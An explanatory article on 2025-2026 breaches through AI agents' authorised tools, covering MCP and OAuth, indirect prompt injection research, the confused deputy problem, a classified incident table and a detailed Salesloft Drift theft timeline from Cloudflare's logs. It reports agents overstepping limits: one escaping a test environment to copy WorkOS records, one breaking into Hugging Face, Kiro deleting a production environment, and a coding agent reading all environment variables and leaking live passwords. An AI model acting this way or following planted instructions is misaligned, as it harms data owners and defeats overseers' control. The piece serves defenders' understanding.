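# Data breaches of 2025 and 2026 that came through an AI agent's authorised tools

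## How can an AI agent's own permissions be used against its owner?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools on behalf of a person or organisation. A tool is any outside function the agent can call, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or resetting a password. An agent needs access to be useful, so its owner might give it a standing connection to the customer database or permission to read and send company email. In a series of incidents in 2025 and 2026, attackers used access that owners had already granted to their agents to reach private data, credentials and accounts.

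The number of these tools has grown quickly, and a rising share of them take actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a support worker at a software company asks an agent to summarise ticket 4812, in which a customer complains that invoices will not export. The ticket is stored in a helpdesk system that another firm runs.

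The worker types the request into the host, the application that holds the conversation and passes it to the model. Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the project's main development kits when it released its July 2026 version. The helpdesk firm in this example runs an MCP server, the program that offers the tools. The host requests a list of the server's tools and receives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the arguments it accepts. One tool fetches a ticket by its number. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host combines the tools from all its connected servers into a single registry for the model, so the ticket reader may well be listed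 alongside a tool that sends email.

The model only produces text, so it cannot open the ticket itself. But that text can include a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as "fetch ticket, number 4812". When the host carries out the request, the result is a tool call, which is one use of a tool with a particular operation, target and arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them based on the context and the user's prompt. The same document recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. Because this is only a recommendation, a host that runs calls without asking anyone can still conform to the standard.

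The helpdesk will not give a customer's ticket to an unknown program, so the host sends a stored credential with the call. This is usually an OAuth token, which lets one application act in another on behalf of a user or company without their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) uses the example of a customer who wants a printing service to print pictures she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in to a server that the site trusts and approves the printing service's access, and the server issues the service a token. The printing service never learns her password, and she can later revoke its access without changing that password.

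Each token has a lifetime and a scope, which is the list of operations it permits, usually fixed when the token is issued. Someone in the IT department at the support worker's company may have clicked through an approval months ago for a scope that covers reading tickets, writing replies and looking up customer records. When a token expires, the host can often use a second credential, called a refresh token, to get a new one without anyone approving the connection again.

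The helpdesk's server confirms that the token is valid and returns the ticket as text. The host adds this text to the conversation, which the model then uses to either write the summary or propose another tool call.

### Who is calling, and what may they do?

When the helpdesk answers a request, authentication establishes who or what is making it. A separate check, authorisation, decides whether that requester may do what it asks. A bank clerk who looks at a passport has authenticated the customer, but must still find out whether that customer may draw on the account.

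An OAuth token links a call to an application the company approved, and its scope sets in advance which kinds of operation that application may perform. But a scope that covers reading tickets covers every ticket in the company's account. The worker asked only about ticket 4812, and the token doesn't record that. More generally, Surapani and colleagues argue that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for a specific request.

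Narrower tokens are one possible remedy. They would apply the old security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. This is hard to do for an agent because it chooses its steps as it works, so nobody knows in advance which tickets it will need. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sought advice on questions including how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Owners who cannot predict an agent's actions tend to grant any access it might need.

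The design of MCP also affects who could catch an unsuitable call. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host and that a server receives only the context necessary for its function. This keeps the worker's conversation private from the helpdesk firm, but the server receives a tool name, some arguments and a token without the sentence that prompted them. The standard therefore makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and handling users' authorisation decisions. If the host runs whatever the model proposes, the server has little basis for detecting that a call is unrelated to the worker's request.

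### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

When a helpdesk worker asks an AI agent about a ticket, the agent also reads text written by the customer, who on many helpdesks can be anyone who fills in a web form. The model receives the request and the ticket in one sequence, together with the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) attributes the vulnerability to this mixing. Models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably tell which instructions came from someone entitled to give them.

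The programmer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection for the resulting attack, in which a model treats an attacker's text as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads. In the helpdesk example, an attacker could write a ticket that tells the agent, for example, to look up other customers' records and put them in the reply. If the model follows those directions, it proposes a new tool call. The host runs that call with the same token as before, and every operation is within the token's scope.

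Databases have a similar problem. For nearly thirty years, attackers have typed fragments of SQL, the language of database queries, into web forms, and badly built sites have executed them as commands. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input separately so that the database engine never executes the input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same fix for prompt injection. He argues that a language model only predicts the next fragment of text from the text so far and has no separate channel for data, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. In one of his examples, a recruitment system uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it.

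Developers try to supply the missing boundary with chat formats that tag each passage as coming from the operator, the user or a tool. Some also train models to rank these sources, with tool output at the bottom. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how the tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from that activity. Because the words were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation tagged entirely as user text, including passages the model had written as its own reasoning. The style of those passages outweighed the tag, and they still registered as the model's reasoning at 85% and as user text at 2%.

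Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the classifier measured the least to 70% where it measured the most. In a separate test, a plain planted command worked no more than 2% of the time on most of the models. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. But an attacker can reword and try again, and Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers, by doing this, routinely achieved success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

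An AI agent can follow the wrong source even when no attacker is involved. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models tasks in which up to five sources contained incompatible instructions. In one trial, the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specified a different style of capitalisation for the same field names, and a small Qwen 3 model followed the tool result. Across 1.89 million scored replies, every Qwen model followed later lines over an operator's policy placed first in most conflicts between them, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they acted at all. The conflicts were over things like formatting and file locations, so the figures do not measure how easily someone could steal data from the same models. Users might not notice such conflicts, however, because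 the models flagged or hedged them in at most 2.92% of the replies that settled a two-way conflict.

### The confused deputy

Programs misused their permissions on other people's behalf long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler translates a user's source code into something the machine can run.

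The compiler was stored in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and kept them in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the file, destroying the billing information.

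Every check in this story worked as designed. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who had started it and its own licence. It was meant to use the licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one applied. Such a program is called a confused deputy. It has more authority than the requester, and the requester gets it to use that authority on the requester's behalf.

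Hardy adds that the code for writing the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler the extra licence. The same can happen with agents. A malicious ticket can do limited harm through an assistant that only summarises tickets. Once the owner connects that assistant to the customer database, the same summarising task becomes dangerous, even though nobody has changed how the assistant performs it.

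Tymshare first patched the system so that a program could choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. Users could then pass the compiler only the capabilities they already had. David C doubts that a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy", can be fixed as completely. The compiler could be misled by a file name in one particular operation, but a model can be misled by any passage it reads, including wordings that nobody has thought of yet. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which whoever controls the text also controls the tools.

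### Three routes to an agent's permissions

The simplest attack is to steal the agent's credential, which bypasses the model altogether. An ordinary OAuth token works for whoever holds it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that a thief who finds tokens in a client's storage or a server's logs can send "requests that appear legitimate to resource servers". With the token from the helpdesk example, a thief could download every ticket in scope until the token expired or somebody revoked it. The document recommends short-lived tokens to limit the damage, though a thief who steals a refresh token can use it to get new ones.

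Other attackers chat directly with an agent that serves the public and ask for something it can provide but they are not entitled to have. This comes closest to Hardy's story, with a chat window in place of the compiler's command line. For example, an assistant that can reset passwords helps customers who are locked out, but something needs to check that the person in the chat owns the account. If the only check is the model's impression of the conversation, a persuasive stranger may pass it.

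The remaining route is to plant text or software that the agent will use. The attacker may never interact with the agent directly. Planted text can sit in an email, a web page or a support ticket until someone else's ordinary request leads the agent to read it. Willison describes an exploit of this kind against GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issue reports that anyone may file, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. He calls that combination of abilities the lethal trifecta. The cases he lists are mostly researchers' reports, and the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, so they show that the method works but are little evidence of how often criminals have used it. A malicious add-on that runs on the same machine as the agent, with the same access, has an advantage over planted text because it does not need to persuade the model.

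An intruder who breaks through a network perimeter finds a flaw in an internet-facing server, or gets an employee to run a malicious program, and then moves from machine to machine towards the data. Firewalls and monitoring software look for signs of this, such as unfamiliar programs and unexpected connections. But when an attacker uses an agent's permissions, the service that holds the data receives a well-formed request with a valid token, for an operation the owner approved. The firewall lets the request through because the owner chose to allow such requests. A defender can notice only the volume and timing of the requests, and perhaps the address they came from.

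An attacker may still need a conventional break-in to steal the tokens, but it can happen at a different company from the one that loses the data. If an agent's supplier stores tokens for hundreds of customers, an intruder there can read all of those customers' records without entering any of their networks.

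## Which reported breaches fit, and how well are they attested?

Security firms and journalists describe several kinds of event as AI agent breaches. In confirmed misuse, an attacker got real data, credentials or accounts through access meant for an agent. In demonstrations, researchers made a live product leak data and told the vendor how. In exposures, an agent revealed or damaged something without an attacker being involved. In AI-assisted intrusions, an attacker used AI to break into systems that may not have contained any agents.

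Only confirmed misuse is direct evidence that attackers have exploited an agent's permissions outside a test. The distinction also matters for defence, because restricting a company's agents will not stop an AI-assisted intruder who never uses them.

### How incident lists mix them

The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes an entry titled *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*. Capsule Security, a security firm, found that text submitted through public forms could make agents built with Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce send out corporate data. Both vendors issued patches. The monitor's AI-generated explanation classes this as an incident because the flaws "were exploited in practice (not just theoretical)", but the entry names no criminal or victim.

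The academic paper *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) opens with three "real-world incidents" in which agents harmed the organisations that deployed them. Two were researchers' demonstrations, on Slack's AI assistant and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the third was a data exposure inside Meta. All three suit the paper's aim of defining a type of harm, but including them in a count of thefts would be misleading.

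*AI Agents Are Creating a New Enterprise Security Gap* (Freestone, 2026) treats five disclosures from one week in June 2026 as describing the same gap. Two were technical attacks on coding assistants, one was an analysis of the MCP standard, and one was an argument about identity systems. The fifth did involve criminals, who sent security firms fake invitations to join OpenAI accounts, but they were deceiving people rather than agents. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, a security vendor.

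Demonstrations are still useful evidence, because they are often the most detailed accounts of how an attack works. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes planted text that made Atlassian's agent send out support tickets and internal documents, despite a setting meant to restrict its web searches. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. EchoLeak and GitLost, two of the best-known leaks, also came from researchers. These findings show that the weakness is widespread in products, but their number may partly reflect how many researchers are now looking.

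### Exposures with no attacker

In mid-March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal AI agent for help with a technical problem on a company forum. According to Bonner's *AI Agents in Production* (2026), someone acted on the agent's advice and exposed a large amount of sensitive company and user data to employees who were not authorised to see it. Meta took about two hours to contain the exposure and rated it "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The company confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data and that a human engineer could have given the same bad advice.

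The agent has a larger role in other accounts. Zhang and Jiang write that it made an unauthorised forum post which exposed operational data, and Tangermann (2026) writes in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that it caused the incident. In Bonner's account, a person had to follow the advice before anything went wrong. This difference affects how much blame the agent deserves, but no attacker started the chain of events in any of these accounts.

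Bonner also discusses a 13-hour outage of an Amazon cloud service in December 2025, which the *Financial Times* linked to Amazon's coding agent Kiro. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro change a customer-facing system without a colleague's approval, and Kiro deleted the environment to rebuild it. Amazon blamed user error. The reported harm was lost service rather than stolen data.

Coding agents can also leak credentials during routine work, without an attacker's involvement. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that could not find a configuration file during a code review. It instead read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords, and leaked some passwords that were still in use.

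### When the attacker brings the AI

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers ran the agent themselves and chose its targets. Capstone Technologies Group's *GTG-1002 Abuses Claude Code While EchoLeak Hits Microsoft 365 Copilot* covers this case alongside EchoLeak, in which researchers showed that an email could make a company's own assistant leak the company's data. Tightening that assistant's permissions would limit EchoLeak but would not keep out GTG-1002.

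The Mexican government intrusions belong in the same category as GTG-1002. The security firm Gambit Security reported in February 2026 that an intruder had used Claude to break into government agencies and take tax and voter records. Similar thefts followed. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes a campaign that got into 429 WordPress administration panels and took records from four organisations. Ofonagoro's *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (2026) reports that one operator used agents to automate more than 100 attacks and compromised 27 organisations.

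A test at the consulting firm McKinsey is easier to misclassify because both the attacker and the target were AI systems. In late February 2026 the security startup CodeWall used its own autonomous agent to test Lilli, the AI platform that more than 43,000 McKinsey employees use. According to DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026), the agent had no credentials but could read and change the production database within two hours. It reached 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files.

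CodeWall's agent got into Lilli through SQL injection, an old kind of database attack. Lilli's search function handled the values in each request safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into its database queries. The agent put fragments of a query into those names, read the error messages that came back and refined its attempts over 15 rounds until real data appeared. The attack did not require manipulating Lilli's model. McKinsey had invited outsiders to look for flaws through a disclosure programme, and it fixed this one within hours. A forensic review found no evidence that unauthorised parties had accessed client data.

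The flaw was more dangerous in an AI platform because the same database held 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that govern how Lilli answers. CodeWall's agent could have rewritten them. An attacker with that access could have changed the advice Lilli gave to consultants without altering its code.

In October 2026 at least nine companies that provide platforms for AI developers disclosed security incidents. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) grouped them as a wave of attacks by agents, though the causes the victims had given so far varied. Three companies blamed stolen credentials, one suspected a supplier and another blamed an old system. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes a breach at Railway, which hosts customers' software. The intruder chained several exploits, moved between systems and decrypted settings belonging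 to at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

Many of these intruders were looking for keys to paid language models. Read and McCarthy, of the cloud security firm Wiz, tracked one stolen key that was used for about 800,000 model calls in thirty hours. The thief was running models at the victim's expense, which is different from using an agent's tools to read the victim's data.

Early reports can also get the attacker wrong. On 4 November, Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026) listed WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software, among the victims of hackers. Two days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* attributed the intrusion to a security researcher's AI agent, which had escaped from an isolated test environment. The researcher had been running cybersecurity benchmarks with ARTEX, an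 automated attack framework.

The agent found an internal sales tool that WorkOS had accidentally left open to the internet. It guessed a weak password meant for developers' own machines, and on 30 October it copied customer records in bulk, including contact details and summaries of sales calls. An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, but the claim that the data has since been deleted rests on the researcher's word. WorkOS had never authorised the agent, so the case is closest to the AI-assisted intrusions, although no person chose the target. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) documents another case of this kind, in which an AI laboratory's agent broke into Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, in July and moved through its systems.

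### Two confirmed thefts from late 2026

The clearest new case of confirmed misuse comes from Mittwald, a German web host whose MCP server let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. An attacker found a flaw in the server, read the session tokens of customers who used it and compromised 56 customer projects. A session token proves that someone has already logged in, so the attacker did not need passwords.

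The attacker stole tokens from a service that existed to give agents access. Mittwald also believes the attacker used AI tools, but this is much less certain than the theft because the company's only evidence is the timing of entries in its logs.

The other case is larger but fits this category less well. Airbyte copies data between business applications, so customers give it credentials for their databases and other systems. In *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, Airbyte's chief executive traces the intrusion to two weaknesses (Tricot, 2026). One of the company's MCP servers had insufficient security controls, and its Connector Builder, a feature for creating new connections, could reach the company's internal network.

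The attacker began probing both of them in the early hours of 16 November, Pacific time. By 11 a.m. the attacker had reached the system that builds Airbyte's software and the secrets stored there, and at 6:20 p.m. began reading customers' credentials. Staff declared a security incident about four hours later and had shut down the whole cloud service by 4:45 the next morning.

Airbyte confirmed, or could not rule out, that the attacker had read the credentials of about 20% of its cloud customers. It found no evidence that the attacker took the data Airbyte was copying for those customers, but the attacker could use any stolen credentials directly against the customers' own systems.

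On 25 November the attacker used access from the same intrusion to publish tampered versions of Airbyte's platform and nine of its connectors on Docker Hub, where users download software. For a few hours, anyone who installed them risked sending more credentials to an outside server. Airbyte replaced the tampered versions that afternoon.

The Airbyte breach counts as confirmed misuse here because one of the ways in was a server built to give agents tools, and the attacker took standing access that customers had delegated to software. However, Tricot does not describe anyone tricking an agent, and the stolen credentials belonged to data connectors. Tricot thinks the attacker most likely used ARTEX, which would also make the intrusion AI-assisted. An outside forensics firm supported the company's conclusion that it had contained the incident, but Tricot does not explain what was wrong with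 the MCP server's controls.

Attackers also abused trusted connections in cases where nobody has shown that an agent was involved. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an intruder at Klue, a market-intelligence company, reached customers' Salesforce records through Klue's integrations. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how an intruder used credentials from an account associated with Qubole, a data-processing company, to enter customers' cloud systems that October. Both resemble the 2025 theft from Salesloft Drift, except that Drift's stolen tokens belonged to an AI chatbot product. Part of the danger therefore comes from giving suppliers standing access, which companies did long before they had agents.

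### The main incidents

Five of the main incidents count as confirmed misuse. They are the thefts at Drift, Mittwald and Airbyte, the takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, and the compromise of the coding assistant Cline.

| Date | Incident | Class | Route | Data or access reached | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Demonstration | Planted email | Company data open to the assistant | Researchers' disclosure |
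| August 2025 | Salesloft Drift | Confirmed misuse | Stolen OAuth tokens | Customers' Salesforce records | Investigators' and victims' reports |
| September 2025 | GTG-1002 | AI-assisted intrusion | Attackers ran Claude Code | Systems at a few of about 30 targets | Anthropic's report |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Mexican government | AI-assisted intrusion | Intruder used Claude | Tax and voter records | Gambit Security's report |
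| February 2026 | Cline | Confirmed misuse | Planted text and a stolen token | Power to publish Cline's software | Company and researcher accounts |
| February 2026 | McKinsey's Lilli | AI-assisted intrusion, by a tester | SQL injection | Chat messages, files and system prompts | DHInsights |
| March 2026 | Meta "Sev 1" | Exposure | Employee followed an agent's advice | Internal data, visible to other staff | Bonner |
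| By June 2026 | Instagram takeovers | Confirmed misuse | Requests to a support assistant | User accounts | Tangermann |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face | AI-assisted intrusion | An AI laboratory's agent broke in | Internal systems | Hugging Face |
| October 2026 | Railway | Suspected AI-assisted intrusion | Chained exploits | Settings from up to 100,000 workspaces | Cooper and colleagues |
| October 2026 | WorkOS | AI-assisted intrusion, unintended | Exposed tool with a weak password | Sales and support records | WorkOS |
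| By November 2026 | Mittwald | Confirmed misuse | Session tokens read from an MCP server | 56 customer projects | David, from Mittwald's report |
| November 2026 | Airbyte | Confirmed misuse, partial fit | MCP server and internal network access | Customers' stored credentials | Tricot |

### How common are such breaches?

Five cases is a minimum, because a thief with a valid token leaves few signs, and a company that notices the breach may not publish what it found.

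The most widely repeated estimate is far higher. Gravitee, which sells software for managing AI agents, surveyed executives and technical staff and reported in 2026 that 88% of organisations had experienced a confirmed or suspected agent security incident. This figure includes unconfirmed suspicions, and an incident need not involve an attacker or lost data. Respondents were also judging their own organisations. The survey is reasonable evidence that people who run agents often see something that worries them, but it does not show that 88% of organisations have had a breach.

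Self-reports could also miss real thefts. Bonner cites a survey by his own firm, HiddenLayer, in which 31% of organisations could not tell whether they had suffered a breach involving an agent. Such an organisation might overlook a theft or report harmless activity as a suspected incident.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. These are enough to show that exposures and accidents are a practical problem, but they cannot provide a rate because the paper has no total number of agents to compare them against. It also excludes theft by design.

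In 2026, Google measured malicious prompt injections on public web pages. This can show that people are planting instructions for agents to find, but not that an agent read a given page, followed its instructions or had anything worth stealing. It also excludes emails, support tickets and private documents, which an agent with access to company data may read every day.

Even deciding whether planted text is malicious is hard. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company used prompts to ask visiting agents for local data and their operating instructions. The prompts were part of its anti-abuse measures, and it says it will stop using them. An automated scan would have trouble distinguishing these prompts from those written by a data thief.

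There is better evidence that criminals are interested in this kind of attack. In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for it. In September, eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) described attacks Wiz recorded on decoy servers, including credential theft and prompt injection. The attackers were real, but the decoys held no real customers' data, so Wiz's records are evidence of attempts rather than losses.

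That same month the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an MCP flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) traces it to LiteLLM, a gateway to language models. The flaw was a failure of authentication rather than authorisation, because in some circumstances the software replaced the caller's identity with an empty one and let the request continue.

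*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" over three weeks in November. Here the term means attacks that intruders carried out with agents, so such attacks could keep increasing even if nobody misused a victim's own agent.

Gravitee, HiddenLayer, Cyera and Wiz all sell security or management products, and a broad definition of an incident helps their sales. Some of their research is still detailed and specific, such as Wiz's account of the stolen key. Airbyte and WorkOS damaged their own reputations by admitting that they had lost customers' information, which makes the basic facts credible, but as victims they had reason to describe the damage as narrowly as they could.

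## How did a sales chatbot's tokens open hundreds of customer databases?

In August 2025 an intruder used OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, to copy records out of many companies' Salesforce accounts. Businesses use Salesforce's online database to track customers, pending sales and often support requests. The intruder took the tokens from Drift's maker, Salesloft, which held them on its customers' behalf, and so did not have to break into Salesforce or trick the chat agent.

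### Why companies let a chatbot into Salesforce

Drift appeared as a chat window on a company's website. Salesloft's *Chat Agent* describes it as an "always-on seller" that answers visitors, identifies likely buyers and books meetings with sales staff. Cloudflare, whose network protects and speeds up other companies' websites, used Drift so that visitors to its own site could contact the company.

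The agent was more useful if it knew who the visitors were. Drift's *Salesforce Integration* promised to greet people from companies the sales team was pursuing with a personal message, pass important contacts to the right salesperson and file the conversations in Salesforce. According to GZ Consulting's *Drift for Salesforce*, the integration also created and updated records of potential buyers and stored a transcript when each chat closed.

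A chatbot also has to do this at night, when nobody at the company is logged in. Salesforce's *Scope Parameter Values* confirms that refresh tokens allow this.

None of these descriptions mentions support cases, Salesforce's term for customers' help requests and the related correspondence. A reply in *How can Drift be integrated into Salesforce?*, on the software review site G2, lists the records Drift worked with as leads, contacts, conversations and meetings, plus read-only access to accounts and pending deals. The reply is closer to a sales pitch than a specification, but it agrees with the other descriptions.

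The chatbot's connection to Salesforce could give it access to much more data than its job required. CrankWheel's *Salesforce Integration*, a help page for a different product, explains that its Salesforce scopes "govern how the app talks to Salesforce, not which records it can access". The records depend on the permissions of the user who approved the connection, so if that user can open support cases, the application can too. The public accounts of the theft do not list Drift's scopes, but they show that its connection at Cloudflare could read support cases.

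### From Salesloft's code to its customers' tokens

The intrusion began on 22 March 2025, four and a half months before the first known export of customer data. That date comes from Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Between March and June the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where companies store source code, and downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Later the intruder got into Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services, a cloud host, and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

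When Salesloft published the main findings in September, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the intruder entered the GitHub account. It is also unclear how the intruder got from GitHub to AWS. Mandiant found that the intruder had used Salesloft's GitHub credentials to search for secrets, and had copied code and secrets held in environment variables. Cloudflare (2026), in its first annual threat report, describes the intruder searching code and its past versions with TruffleHog, a free program that finds passwords and keys. The intruder may well have found a key to Drift's cloud systems this way, but neither company confirms it.

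Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the intruder access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Salesloft had collected these tokens because its agent needed a working connection to every customer it served.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google report by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), states that the exports ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder used a Python program to automate the theft at each organisation. It counted the records, downloaded data on accounts, users, pending deals and support cases, and sent the results to outside servers. The intruder then searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Larsen and colleagues concluded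 that these credentials were the main aim. Support cases can contain them because customers paste in settings and error logs when something breaks. When CyberScoop reported the theft in late August, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in the investigations it was then conducting.

Austin Larsen, the lead author, told CyberScoop that Google knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. This figure counts companies the intruder may have reached, not confirmed thefts. Salesforce said that "a small number" of customers were affected and that its own platform had no flaw. Several victims identified themselves, including the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Its *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes the stolen data as mostly business contacts, internal sales information and basic case data. Other victims found passwords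 and system configurations in their stolen support records, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm MWE.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, and Google said the attacks then stopped. Salesloft said the incident did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce.

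On 28 August, about a week after that reassurance, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for "Drift Email", another of the product's connections, and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts linked to Drift, so the intruder could not use them to read other mailboxes at the same companies. Google now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the stolen tokens also covered services including Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Google has published evidence that the intruder used tokens for Salesforce and email, but not for these other services.

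Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion ends on 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. Salesloft brought the chatbot back on 16 September after replacing customers' tokens and its own passwords. By then, members of a Telegram channel had claimed responsibility for the theft without offering proof. Larsen told Krebs he saw no compelling evidence linking the theft to any known group.

### Five days in Cloudflare's records

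Cloudflare (2025) published a log of the theft from its own Salesforce account, timed to the second in UTC. Few victims have shown so fully how a stolen agent credential looks to the service that receives it.

Salesforce could check that the token was valid, that its scope covered requests from software, that the user account behind the connection could read the type of record requested, and that the volume stayed within Salesforce's limits. It could also check the network address, but only for customers who had set an allowed range. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that such a restriction blocked a stolen Drift token at Okta, a login-software company.

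The intruder first appears in the log on 9 August, outside Salesforce, testing an API token (a password for software) that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers. The token was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where the intruder got it, but suggests it could have come from another company that used Drift.

At 22:14:08 on 12 August, the intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen Drift credential, which still worked because nobody had revoked it. One second later, the intruder requested a list of every type of record in the account. The request was unremarkable, since connected software often has to find out how a customer has organised its data.

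The intruder came back the next evening and, within nine seconds of logging in, listed the record types again, looked up the structure of a support case and ran a broad query on the cases. Cloudflare counts this query as the start of the data theft. It was also the first request that plainly had little to do with a sales chatbot, and a Cloudflare employee who knew what Drift was for might have wondered why it needed support correspondence. But Salesforce could check only whether the Drift user had permission to read cases, and the user did.

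The intruder spent most of 14 August mapping Cloudflare's Salesforce system. Soon after midnight, the intruder counted Cloudflare's accounts, contacts and users. At 04:34 the intruder requested up to 5,000 rows of history about the staff assigned to cases, and shortly after 11:09 confirmed that this was the live system and not a test copy. The intruder then pulled the details of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept. Cloudflare believes the intruder wanted to stay under that limit to avoid detection.

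A limit on volume could hardly have caught any of this. A count returns a single number, however large the table, and Salesforce publishes its request limits so that software can stay within them. The combination of requests to measure the whole database and to learn how the support team worked might have looked odd coming from a chatbot, but somebody would have had to compare the requests with one another and with Drift's purpose to notice.

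The intruder stayed away for about two days, then logged in again at 19:26 on 16 August and asked for the number of support cases.

The main theft took place the next morning. The intruder logged in at 11:11:23 from a new address at a different hosting company and counted Cloudflare's support cases once more. At 11:11:56 the intruder started exporting the text of the cases through Salesforce's Bulk API, a feature for moving large sets of records. The export finished at 11:15:18, three minutes and 22 seconds later.

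The change of IP address was a better warning than the large size of the transfer, since the Bulk API exists for large transfers. Salesloft states that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, and its list of malicious addresses includes both of those in Cloudflare's log. The logins still succeeded, so Salesforce was evidently not enforcing Drift's address range for this connection.

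The intruder deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished. This removed the most obvious trace of the theft, but Cloudflare's staff could later reconstruct what had happened from other logs.

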